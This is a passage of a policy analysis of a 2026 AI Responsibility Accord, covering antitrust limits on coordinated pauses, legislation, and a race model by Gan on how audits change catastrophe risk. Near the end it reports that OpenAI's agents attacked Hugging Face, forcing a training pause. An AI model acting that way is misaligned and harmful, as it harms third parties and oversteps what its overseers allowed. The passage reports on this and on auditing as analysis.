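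Competition law is an obstacle because an agreement between rivals to develop more slowly can look like a cartel. Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be both the industry's most valuable safety measure and the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The promise by the accord's signatories to meet regularly and set standards may add to the concern.

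Legislation could solve both problems, because companies bound by the same legal limit don't need an agreement with one another, and the limit also binds companies that refuse to volunteer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation alongside Anthropic's own voluntary measures. The Accord says only that turning its commitments into law may make sense over time.

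### What Gan's model shows about the Accord

Gan finds that the Accord, which sets no speed limit, would not slow the race even if Congress made all of it compulsory. A voluntary promise to go slower would not hold, because each lab would do better by speeding up again.

Audits could still reduce the danger. Suppose they made safety research 25 percent more productive. If the three labs in the model kept the same speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs respond to the lower danger by raising their research share from 50 to 61 percent, which cancels about a quarter of that reduction and leaves the probability at 66 percent.

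These results come from a model that leaves out most of what the Accord is supposed to do. Gan doesn't model the monitoring, so he cannot say how often an auditor would catch a dangerous AI model. He also fixes the amount of safety research. In his model, income from customers doesn't count, so a lab free to choose would move computing power from customers to safety. The model therefore cannot show whether real companies need outside pressure to spend more on safety.

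Each lab in the model also keeps the same research share throughout, so none can stop when it discovers a problem, as real companies sometimes do. Axios reports that Altman said the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its training. If auditors found such problems earlier and companies paused each time, the Accord would slow development somewhat without setting a speed limit. But the Accord doesn't require companies to pause, and if one paused alone, its rivals would still carry on.
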